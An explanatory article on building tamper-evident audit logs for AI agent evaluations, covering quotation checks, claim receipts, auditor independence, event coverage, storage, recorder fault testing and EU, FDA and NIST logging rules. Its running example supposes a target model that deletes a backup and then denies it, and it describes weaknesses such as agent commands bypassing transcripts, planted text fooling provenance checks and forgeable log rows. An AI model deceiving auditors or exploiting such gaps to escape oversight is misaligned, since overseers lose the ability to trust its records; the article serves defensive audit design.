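Some of Inspect's defaults suit research better than disputes. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The testing firm would want to keep them all so that it could compare a disputed message with the provider's original reply. When an operator retries a failed evaluation, Inspect writes a new log but tries to reuse completed samples. A log created on Thursday can therefore contain Wednesday's conversations, so a reader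 needs the samples' times as well as the log's.

Recording can also fail in a mature tool. Recent release notes from UK AISI list a fix to stop agent commands from bypassing the transcript.

### Quotation by reference

A message number, such as the 17 in the example, doesn't protect against misquotation. The auditor could cite a real message and attribute words to it that it doesn't contain. The runtime can prevent this by treating every quotation as a reference that it has to look up:

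1. The auditor gives a message number and the exact words it relies on.
2. The runtime fetches that message from its own transcript and checks who wrote it.
3. It searches the message for the words.
4. If they occur exactly once, the runtime stores its own copy of them, their start and end positions, and a hash of the whole message.
5. Otherwise, it refuses the finding and tells the auditor why.

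The auditor could identify a passage by its position instead of its words, but language models are weak at counting, and a wrong position would silently select the wrong passage.

Suppose message 17 reads, in full, "The cleanup is finished. I have not deleted any backups." The table shows a faithful quotation and an invented one. The hash is made up and shortened.

| | Faithful quotation | Invented quotation |
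|---|---|---|
| Auditor's reference | Message 17, "I have not deleted any backups." | Message 17, "I never touched the March backup." |
| Writer of message 17 | The target | The target |
| Search result | One match, from position 25 to 56 | No match |
| What the recorder stores | The target's words, the positions and the hash 9b41 | The attempt, marked as refused |
| What the auditor receives | An entry number | A notice that message 17 does not contain these words |

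The invented quotation is close in meaning to what the target wrote, and the auditor may have paraphrased from memory. The auditor can reread the message and file a corrected finding, but it might also keep its conclusion and look for any words that match. The refused attempt should stay in the log, because an auditor that often misquotes is less reliable even when its later attempts pass.

The search can ignore differences in spacing or quotation mark style, but it shouldn't allow a missing word. If it did, "I have deleted any backups" would match "I have not deleted any backups." A short extract such as "deleted any backups" can mislead even though it matches exactly, so the firm should show readers the whole message with the quotation marked. Message numbers also have to stay unique when the auditor rolls the conversation back, or "message 17" could refer to three different replies.

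Checking who wrote each passage keeps the auditor from quoting its own words as the target's. It also keeps the target's text labelled as the target's, even when that text imitates a log entry.

### Tying each claim to its source and its run

An exact quotation from session 4472 can end up wrongly attached to a finding from session 4471, and each would pass a check on its own. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, propose a receipt that joins the two. They designed it for agents that answer questions from documents, but the target's messages could replace the documents.

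For every claim, the receipt gives the number of the event in which the agent made it, its start and end positions there, and a hash of its text. For every source, it gives the document and passage, the positions, a hash and the exact quotation. The runtime also hashes the ordered list of events up to the answer. It then combines everything, which in simplified form is

receipt = H(events ‖ claim ‖ claim's position ‖ sources ‖ versions)

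Here "versions" covers the run's settings and the version of each document. Moving the claim, quotation or run into another receipt changes an input to the hash, so it no longer matches.

To test this, the researchers started from valid receipts and swapped one part at a time, trying each of ten kinds of swap 128 times. The check caught 1,275 of the 1,280 swaps and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid receipts. Because the checks are deterministic, the five misses suggest a problem in the software or the test cases rather than chance.

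When the researchers moved a claim to a different receipt, the joined receipt detected 99% of the swaps. A system that stored citations and the log separately detected 18%, or 23% if the citation and the log shared a run number. A session number on each finding is therefore not enough to tie the finding to its quotation.

The checks took under half a millisecond per run, and the receipts added about 17% to storage. The design assumes an honest runtime and logger. Outsiders can rerun one small example from the published package but need more data to recompute the main results.

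### Whether a quotation supports a finding

Hu and colleagues keep the receipt check separate from the question of whether the source supports the claim. In another test, they made ten kinds of change to each of 16 valid receipts, producing 160 altered receipts. The software rejected all 144 that had a structural fault, such as a wrong hash or a missing source. It accepted the other 16, in which the claim shared enough words with the source to pass but the source did not support it.

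A larger test used 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people judged each pair without seeing the software's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The last column below divides the first rate by the second to give the weight of a pass, the same formula used for a log entry. That column is not from the paper.

| Check | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Weight of a pass |
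|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 99% | 94% | 1.06 to 1 |
| At least half the claim's words appear in the passage | 89% | 32% | 2.7 to 1 |
| A language model judges support | 89% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| Word overlap plus rules for numbers, names, dates and opposites | 85% | 7% | 12 to 1 |

So a valid receipt is almost no evidence that a source supports a claim. The rules in the last row did best here, and they accepted only 9% of unsupported claims even when the wording was of a kind the researchers had not used to design the rules.

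However, these rules would work poorly for the testing firm. For example, the claim "The target deleted backups" shares two of its four words with the quotation "I have not deleted any backups," so it passes the overlap rule even though the quotation contradicts it. The list of opposites wouldn't catch the error, because it contains pairs such as "opened" and "closed" but nothing for "not". The correct claim, "The target denied deleting the backup", fails the overlap rule because it shares no words with the quotation.

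Findings about behaviour often depend on negation, tone or intention. The firm could have a second model flag doubtful cases, but models tend to overrate evidence, so a person should read the messages behind any important finding.

### How independent the auditor is

A second model from the same family as the auditor may make the same mistake. The auditor and the target may also be related. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects and takes the lowest as the overall grade.

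| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and target share | What the evidence withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | Model family and version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | Nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Changes by the agent |
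| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud host | Later changes by the operator or provider as well |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No trained component, and no route for the data | Records that the provider invents before sealing them as well |

Suppose the developer pays the testing firm, an outside witness protects the signed log, and the auditor is the same model as the target, with the same tools and hosting. The grades are 2, 0 and 2, so the overall grade is the lowest of the three, 0. Switching the auditor to another vendor's model and tools would raise the overall grade to 2.

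Ghanem and Al-Bander justify the middle column with a formula from reliability engineering. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes both models miss a fault, and q the probability that each misses it for reasons of its own when there is no such shared miss. Then

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

The paper assumes that the audited agent misses 10% of faults and that, when the auditor is a model of the same family, 90% of these misses have a cause that affects both models. This makes γ 0.09 and q about 0.011. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent misses 100, and the auditor catches only about 10 of those. When the auditor is a different vendor's model, the paper puts the share of misses with a common cause at 46%, and the auditor catches about 51 of the 100.

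An auditor's employer may not report everything the auditor catches. With an assumed reporting rate of 90% for an outside firm, the estimated detection rate is 8.9% for a model of the same family and 45.8% for one from a different vendor. With an assumed reporting rate of 60% for an internal team, the same-family detection rate falls to 5.9%.

None of these rates comes from an observed audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of the inputs themselves, and other plausible choices change the 5.9% to anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 46% has some empirical basis in a study where nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, but those judges scored texts and did not conduct audits. The advantage of a different family is plausible, but Ghanem and Al-Bander's model can't prove it because it assumes that shared components cause shared misses.

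The calculation also leaves out false findings, which are the engineer's complaint. An auditor that flagged every session would look perfect by this calculation. The protocol therefore requires auditors to report the false-alarm rate wherever someone has measured it.

The single grade can also mislead. An internal team with the best grades in the other two respects gets an overall grade of 1, but in the model's worst case it detects more (51.6%) than an audit graded 2 in all three respects (45.8%). Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

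### Whether self-reported logs are evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that "an audit built on self-reported logs is a narrative, not evidence". Their model supports this only because they assume that a rewritten log is undetectable unless the records are tamper-evident. An audit without such records therefore scores zero in the worst case, however good it is otherwise. Ordinary provider logs still have some value, since an auditor can use them to find two of the four kinds of fault in the model.

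An entry in a self-reported log is stronger evidence when it counts against the log's author than when it favours them. If a developer's own log shows that its model deleted the backup, that is strong evidence of the deletion, because the developer had little reason to invent it, whereas a log showing no deletion is weak evidence that none occurred. Zhao's proof has the same asymmetry, and most of the unaltered records that Dai and colleagues examined were sound. "A narrative, not evidence" is therefore a fair warning about logs that clear their own author, but too strong as a general rule.

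### What to record when the models are related

The developer may have good reasons to use a related model as auditor, such as cost or secrecy before a release. The record should then allow a reader to discount the finding. Following the protocol, the firm would record these details for both models:

- the model family and version, and the data used for safety training if the developer discloses it
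- the tools, safety filters and hosting, as actually loaded during the run
- which of these details come from the runtime and which only from a vendor's statement.

The last item matters because the stamped model names don't show whether two differently named models share an ancestor. Information about ancestry is a claimed value until someone verifies it. If a vendor withholds it, the protocol limits the middle grade to 1.

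It would also help to record which findings were checked independently. A person, an ordinary program or an unrelated model could recheck the quotation and the deletion, and the entry should name the checker.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to state its scope, meaning whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. They cite a company that hashed web pages but stopped reading at about 8 megabytes, so its hashes were correct but covered only the beginning of longer pages. Likewise, the testing firm should state in its finding how many branches the auditor ran, because a denial in one branch out of three means something different from a denial in all three, even if every quotation is exact.

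### Corrections as new entries

Suppose a reviewer at the firm rereads message 17 on 1 October and lowers the severity from 7 to 4. The recorder should leave entry 2107 unchanged and add a new entry with the old entry's number and hash, both severities, and the reason for the change. The runtime stamps the reviewer's identity and the time, as it does for any other entry. Overwriting the 7 would break the hash chain, and nobody could later tell an honest correction from tampering.

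Similarly, when somebody edits a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and every later one, with an author and a reason, and adds an event about the edit. Changes to a run's labels go into an append-only list.

This history is useful among colleagues but wouldn't satisfy the engineer. The recorded author is whatever name the person making the edit types in, and the function that restores an invalidated sample doesn't require an author or reason. The history is also part of the log file. UK AISI documents how to load a log, change it and write it back to the same place, so anyone with write access could alter a score without using the editing function. The firm could instead take the author's name from the login and give a witness the hash of each saved version.

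Anyone who looks up entry 2107 should see the correction beside it. Otherwise a search could return the old severity of 7, and the developer would have to dispute it again.

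## What to log, how long to keep it and what the rules require

Entry 2107 records a single finding, and the engineer can judge it fairly only if the log also records the events around it. Suppose the conversation had grown too long by message 12, so the runtime replaced the older part with a summary. The summary left out the employee's instruction to keep the March backup, so that instruction was no longer in the target's context when it deleted the file. A log of tool calls would show only the deletion, and the target would look disobedient even though the runtime was at fault.

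Summaries often lose instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which summarising methods kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. The paper recommends logging each time the runtime moves information, for example from a web page into the context, or from the context into a summary or long-term memory.

### Events that need an entry

The table lists what each entry needs in addition to the stamped provenance fields.

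| Event | What the entry should hold | What a reader can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Settings, the messages sent and the reply | What text the model had in its context |
| Tool call and result | Tool, arguments, outcome, and the call each result belongs to | What the agent did, and what came back |
| Approval or refusal | Who decided, the question they saw, the action it covered, and how often the agent used it | Whether the agent had consent |
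| Delegation | The task, the permissions passed on and the result | Which agent acted, and with what authority |
| Memory write | The stored text, its source and its writer | Where a statement in a later session came from |
| Context summary | The text before and after | Whether an instruction survived |
| Rollback | The point of return and what the runtime restored | Whether discarded steps could still have an effect |
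| Configuration change | Old and new prompts, tools, policies and software versions | Which rules applied at the time |
| Recorder start, stop or failure | The reason and the last sequence number | Whether a silent period was really uneventful |

A tool result needs a link to its call because text inside the result can misstate the result's origin. In a replay of existing agent runs that the paper cites, a simple provenance check relied on such text, and one planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each result to a call the runtime had issued fixed this weakness.

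Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model requested separately from the command that ran. The two can differ, for instance if the runtime fills in a default folder. They also record whether the command ran in development, in testing or on a live system, which would matter a lot if the command deleted a backup.

For approvals, they store the question the person saw and recommend a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for securing agents with existing internet standards, likewise requires the agent to obtain a verifiable grant from an authorization server and does not accept a click in the agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. Zhao applied the same rule to email tx-23.

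One approval can also lead to several actions. If an employee approves deleting the oldest backup and the agent repeats the call after a timeout, the second call may delete another backup. A new single-use token for each attempt doesn't prevent this, so the runtime has to count the uses of each approval and store that count outside the conversation.

Existing logs often lack this information. In the same replay, they rarely contained approvals and never timestamps. A program that checked the logs against general rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

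After a rollback, the model's server may still hold intermediate results from the discarded text. Servers often keep these results, known as a KV cache, so they don't have to process the same text again. In tests on seven families of open models, the cache from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the discarded text. This can happen only if the server keeps the session's state after the rollback. Since the testing firm's auditor rolls conversations back, the log should identify the cache in use, or note that the provider doesn't disclose it.

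Logging the recorder's own starts and stops helps explain gaps in the log. The recorder can also write a short entry every minute to show that it is still running. This adds 1,440 entries a day, or about 0.7 megabytes at 512 bytes each.

### What wider coverage reveals

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tests the recommended entries on 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault. The six fault types include a constraint missing from a summary, an approval reused after a rollback, and a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions.

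| What the log covers | Faults detected | Sound runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| OpenTelemetry's fields for language models | 23% | 35% | 11% |
| All transfers of information, checked by ordinary programs | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| All transfers, with some checks by a language model | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The same researchers planted the faults and designed the entries that would reveal them, so the high rates are weak evidence of how well detection would work in real use. The low rates are more informative, because no checking program can find a lost instruction in a log that doesn't cover summaries.

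The links between entries, which show where each piece of text came from, mattered most for tracing a fault to its source. Without those fields, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98% to 48%. Removing the fields on authorization and caches instead lowered it to 65%, and removing the comparisons of text before and after a summary lowered it to 83%.

### Storage for a day's work

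The paper cites a measured overhead of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for Agent Flight Recorder. The overhead of the paper's own recorder was similar, with an average of 524 bytes per entry and a median time of 12.5 to 22 microseconds for most events. Summaries took longer, with a median of 82 microseconds, because the recorder compares the identifiers in the old and new text.

Suppose the testing firm runs 500 sessions a day, each with 50 steps. Each step produces three entries, for a model call, a tool call and a tool result, so the steps in one session produce 150. Approvals, summaries and other events add 10 more per session, so the firm records 80,000 entries a day. At 48 microseconds each, recording them takes less than four seconds of computing time.

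The text takes more space than the entries. Assume that each step adds 6 kilobytes to the conversation, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Every model call sends the whole conversation again, so a recorder that saves each request in full saves the first message 50 times. With n steps that each add s kilobytes, the total is

s × n(n + 1) / 2

For 50 steps, this comes to 7,650 kilobytes, compared with 300 if the recorder stores each message only once. The last row of the table assumes an agent that works from screenshots, with one 500-kilobyte screenshot per step.

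| What the firm stores | Per session | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of 512 bytes, without the text | 82 KB | 41 MB | 15 GB |
| Text, with each message stored once | 300 KB | 150 MB | 55 GB |
| Text of every request in full | 7.7 MB | 3.8 GB | 1.4 TB |
| One screenshot per step | 25 MB | 12.5 GB | 4.6 TB |

The recorder can show what each request contained without copying the text by listing the hashes of the request's messages in order. At 32 bytes per hash, these lists add about 20 megabytes a day.

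At this scale, cost is a poor reason to discard the text of a conversation, though it is a better one for a very large operator. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of a million runs a day with a thousand entries each, which would produce about half a terabyte daily, not counting any text.

Storage is harder to reduce for screenshots than for command output, because a runtime can often fetch the output again but can't recapture a screen that has changed. The paper suggests storing only the relevant part of each screenshot, or only what changed since the last one. Both save space, but a reader may later need a part that the recorder discarded.

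### Full text or hashes

Storing only hashes protects privacy better than storing text. Records in Sharif's draft format, Agent Audit Trail, hold hashes of tool arguments, tool responses and the model's reasoning, and can't contain raw inputs or outputs. A developer who needs the originals has to keep them in a separate system and link them through the record's identifier.

Suppose the firm stores only the hash of message 17 and deletes the text. If the developer has kept its own transcript, the engineer can hash her copy of the message and compare the result with the log. A match shows that her copy is the text the firm hashed. But if no copy survives, nobody can read the target's alleged denial or judge whether it was one. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their recorder, because the blockchain can't supply lost content. Hashes also wouldn't have replaced the logs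 missing after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The testing firm would do better to keep both the hashes and the text. The chained entries would hold the hashes and provenance fields, while an encrypted store with few authorised readers would hold the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends a similar division, with keyed hashes for short identifiers that someone could otherwise guess. The firm most needs to keep text that people may have to interpret, such as instructions, tool arguments, messages quoted in findings and anything a summary removed.

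Whether to log the model's reasoning is harder to decide. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Those are good reasons to leave it out of an ordinary business log. But an audit of deception might lose important evidence if the target mentioned the deletion in its reasoning and then denied it. The firm should agree with the developer beforehand on whether it may keep the reasoning, and should label any it keeps as the model's own account.

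Removing passwords before storage also needs care. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft format for packaging an agent's log as a single file, requires software to replace the value of any argument whose name contains words such as "password", "token" or "key". Some storage services call a file's name its "key", so if the target deleted the March backup through one of them, the log would show "[REDACTED]" instead of the file's name. Rules written for each tool would avoid this, but someone would have to maintain them.

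### Testing the recorder

The testing firm should find out whether its log works before anybody disputes a finding. It can run a short session with a known list of events, introduce one fault at a time and check the result.

| Fault | How to introduce it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| False author | Send a finding that names a human reviewer as its author | The entry names the auditor, with the reviewer only under "claimed" |
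| Deleted entry | Delete a middle entry from one copy of the log and the last entry from another | The chain check reports the first, and comparison with the witness reports the second |
| Missing entry | Make the runtime skip the recorder for one tool call | Comparison with the second record reports an omission |
| Shifted clock | Move the clock back five minutes between two calls, then forward again | Sequence numbers keep rising, and the log shows both changes |
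| Stopped recorder | Kill the recorder in the middle of a session | The runtime refuses the next tool call, somebody receives an alert, and the log shows the gap after a restart |

Deleted entries and entries that were never recorded need separate tests, because the hash chain will still pass verification if the recorder never received the event. If a tester only deletes entries from a finished log, the firm could wrongly conclude that it can detect every omission.

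The clock test also needs a second version, in which the clock is wrong before the session starts and stays wrong, so the log contains no sudden change. Sharif recommends comparing the log's timestamps with those from outside systems, such as the times in tool servers' responses. In the firm's case, if the storage service recorded the deletion at 14:01 and the local log recorded it at 13:56, comparing them would reveal the clock error.

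Stopping the recorder is the hardest test to do well because the timing matters. If the recorder writes an entry only after a tool has finished, and it crashes after the tool deletes a file but before it writes the entry, the log has no record of the deletion. The runtime can prevent this by having the recorder save the request before the tool starts and the result afterwards. A crash in between then leaves a request without a result, so an investigator has a reason to check whether the file still exists.

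The firm should therefore stop the recorder at many random moments. If it stops the recorder 100 times and never loses a request, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The firm should also test with a full disk and with the network disconnected, since either can make the recorder fail without stopping it.

In Sharif's format, an agent that resumes after a crash has to insert an error record that documents the gap. If the session never resumes, a monitoring system should add a closing record marked as a failure. The recorder should stamp the monitoring system as the author of that closing record, or a reader might think the agent wrote it.

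Each round of tests should also include a few unaltered logs, because a program that reported an error every time would otherwise get a perfect score. The person running the checks should not know which logs contain faults. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it updates the runtime, and keep them in sessions marked as tests so that nobody mistakes a planted entry for a real finding.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

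The EU AI Act has three articles that deal with logs, all concerning high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Article 12 requires that such a system can automatically record events over its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to monitor it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, the log must also record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

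Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a deployer runs the system on its own machines, the provider may control no logs, so the deployer's copy may be the only one.

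The articles don't require hash chains, signatures or an outside witness. They don't mention runtime stamping either, although it fits "automatic" recording well. A log that depends on the model calling a tool and supplying the date would be hard to describe as automatic.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them. The duties probably would not cover the testing firm's log of session 4471, because testing a model is not in itself a high-risk use. But if the developer sells the target for screening job applicants, the developer and its customers will need logs of that use.

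Developers should check drafts that claim to implement the Act against the law itself. Sharif's March 2026 draft still gives August 2026 as the starting date. It also misattributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and presents recording the start and end of each use as a general requirement, when the Act requires this only for remote biometric identification. The draft also states that Article 12 requires logging to follow recognised standards, but the adopted article does not.

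### Two American rules on who supplies the time

A 1997 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e), comes closer to runtime stamping. It applies to electronic records that companies keep under FDA regulations, for example in drug manufacturing. It requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" that independently record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure the earlier information. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and make it available to the FDA.

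The rule was written with human operators in mind. A laboratory worker may enter a test result but can't choose the time the system attaches to it. If a language model enters the result, someone might argue that any date it writes is computer-generated, because the model runs on a computer. The word "independently" weighs against that argument, since a date written by the model that entered the result is not an independent record of when the model entered it. This is an interpretation of the rule's purpose, and the text doesn't address language models.

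Control AU-8 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, requires an organisation to generate the timestamps in audit records from internal system clocks. The times must be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) or have a fixed or stated offset from it. A date that the auditor types from its context would not satisfy this control.

AU-9 requires the organisation to protect both the audit information and the logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and to alert designated people when it detects any of these. Optional additions include write-once media, storage on a separate system and cryptographic protection. NIST's set of controls for the most sensitive systems includes the last two. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, plus whatever further action the organisation has chosen, which could be stopping the agent.

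| Rule | Source of the time or entry | Protection of the log | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | The system records events automatically | No method specified | Six months, unless other law differs |
| 21 CFR 11.10(e) | A computer records operators' actions independently | A secure trail that preserves earlier information | As long as the record itself |
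| NIST AU-8 and AU-9 | An internal system clock | Protection from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, with alerts | The organisation decides, under AU-11 |

### Choosing how long to keep the log

The legal minimum may be too short for a dispute. If the testing firm kept its log for only six months, it could delete the finding of 19 August 2026 on 19 February 2027. If a contract let the developer challenge findings for two years, the firm would need to keep the log for at least that long. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems, to leave time for audits and investigations, and for six months for others.

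An agent's memory can also outlast the log of the conversation it came from. Suppose the target saved a note in August that employees no longer need the March backup, and acted on it the following May. If the firm had deleted August's conversations in February, it could not find out who told the target this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore recommends keeping the relevant parts of a conversation for as long as the memory based on them exists.

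Data protection law, by contrast, generally forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The firm can set different retention periods for different parts of the log, for example by deleting most of the text after two years and keeping the entries for five. With the workload above, the entries would take up about 75 gigabytes and the text about 110. Once somebody disputes a finding, the firm should suspend deletion for that session and any sessions it depends on.

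When old entries reach the end of their retention period, the firm can remove them from the start of the chain. It has to keep the hash of the last entry it removed, which is needed to verify the first remaining entry. A witness that already holds this hash and its position can confirm that the firm removed only the older part. The firm also has to keep the public keys and the checking software for as long as the entries they verify.

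### Three internet drafts

No common standard exists yet for logging what agents do. Several proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by publishing it on its website. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it.

Agent Audit Trail and AIVS were both individual drafts in the versions described here. The first version of Sharif's draft is dated 29 March 2026 and was due to expire on 29 September. Stone's is also from March and was due to expire in September. An IETF working group on the identity of software systems has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' proposal and replaced it with a working-group draft called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). Adoption means that the group is developing the text and does not make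 it an approved standard. The table uses the last individual version, from July 2026, and the group may have changed the text since then.

| | Sharif | Stone | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | The agent | The agent's software | The operator's systems, with no particular component named |
| Who signs it | The agent, optionally | The holder of an identity key, optionally | Not specified |
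| Agent's identity | Required in each record | Only through the signature | Required, and authenticated |
| Model version | Optional | No field | Not among the minimum fields |
| Time | Required, with advice to synchronise clocks | Required, but self-reported | Required |
| Tamper-evidence | Hash chain | Hash chain | Required, with no method specified |

Kasselman and colleagues, Sharif, and Stone all use "agent" for the whole program, including the runtime, so a rule that the agent signs its records doesn't settle whether the model takes part in signing. Kasselman and colleagues are the clearest about the model's role. They forbid it access to the agent's credentials, because planted text could trick it into revealing them. They also require the log to contain the agent's authenticated identity, which rules out a name that the model typed. Sharif's and Stone's field definitions allow a developer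 to let the model fill in the session or the time.

A more serious problem with AIVS is that each row's hash leaves out the inputs, outputs and error message. It covers only the row number, session, type of action, tool name, cost, time and previous hash. Stone's draft claims that changing any field of a row will break the chain, but someone could change a stored result from "1 file deleted" to "0 files deleted" and both the chain and the signature would still verify. Adding a hash of the three missing fields to the formula would fix this.

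An AIVS file also contains its own checking program and public key, so a recipient can check it offline without special software. A forger could replace both, so the engineer should use her own copy of the program and a key she received separately. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the file proves whose key it is, and that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain.

None of the three drafts would guarantee that the engineer could learn the target's version. The version number Sharif requires refers to the agent's software, which can stay the same when a developer switches to a new model. The testing firm could use any of these formats, but it would have to make the model version a required field and have the runtime fill it in.
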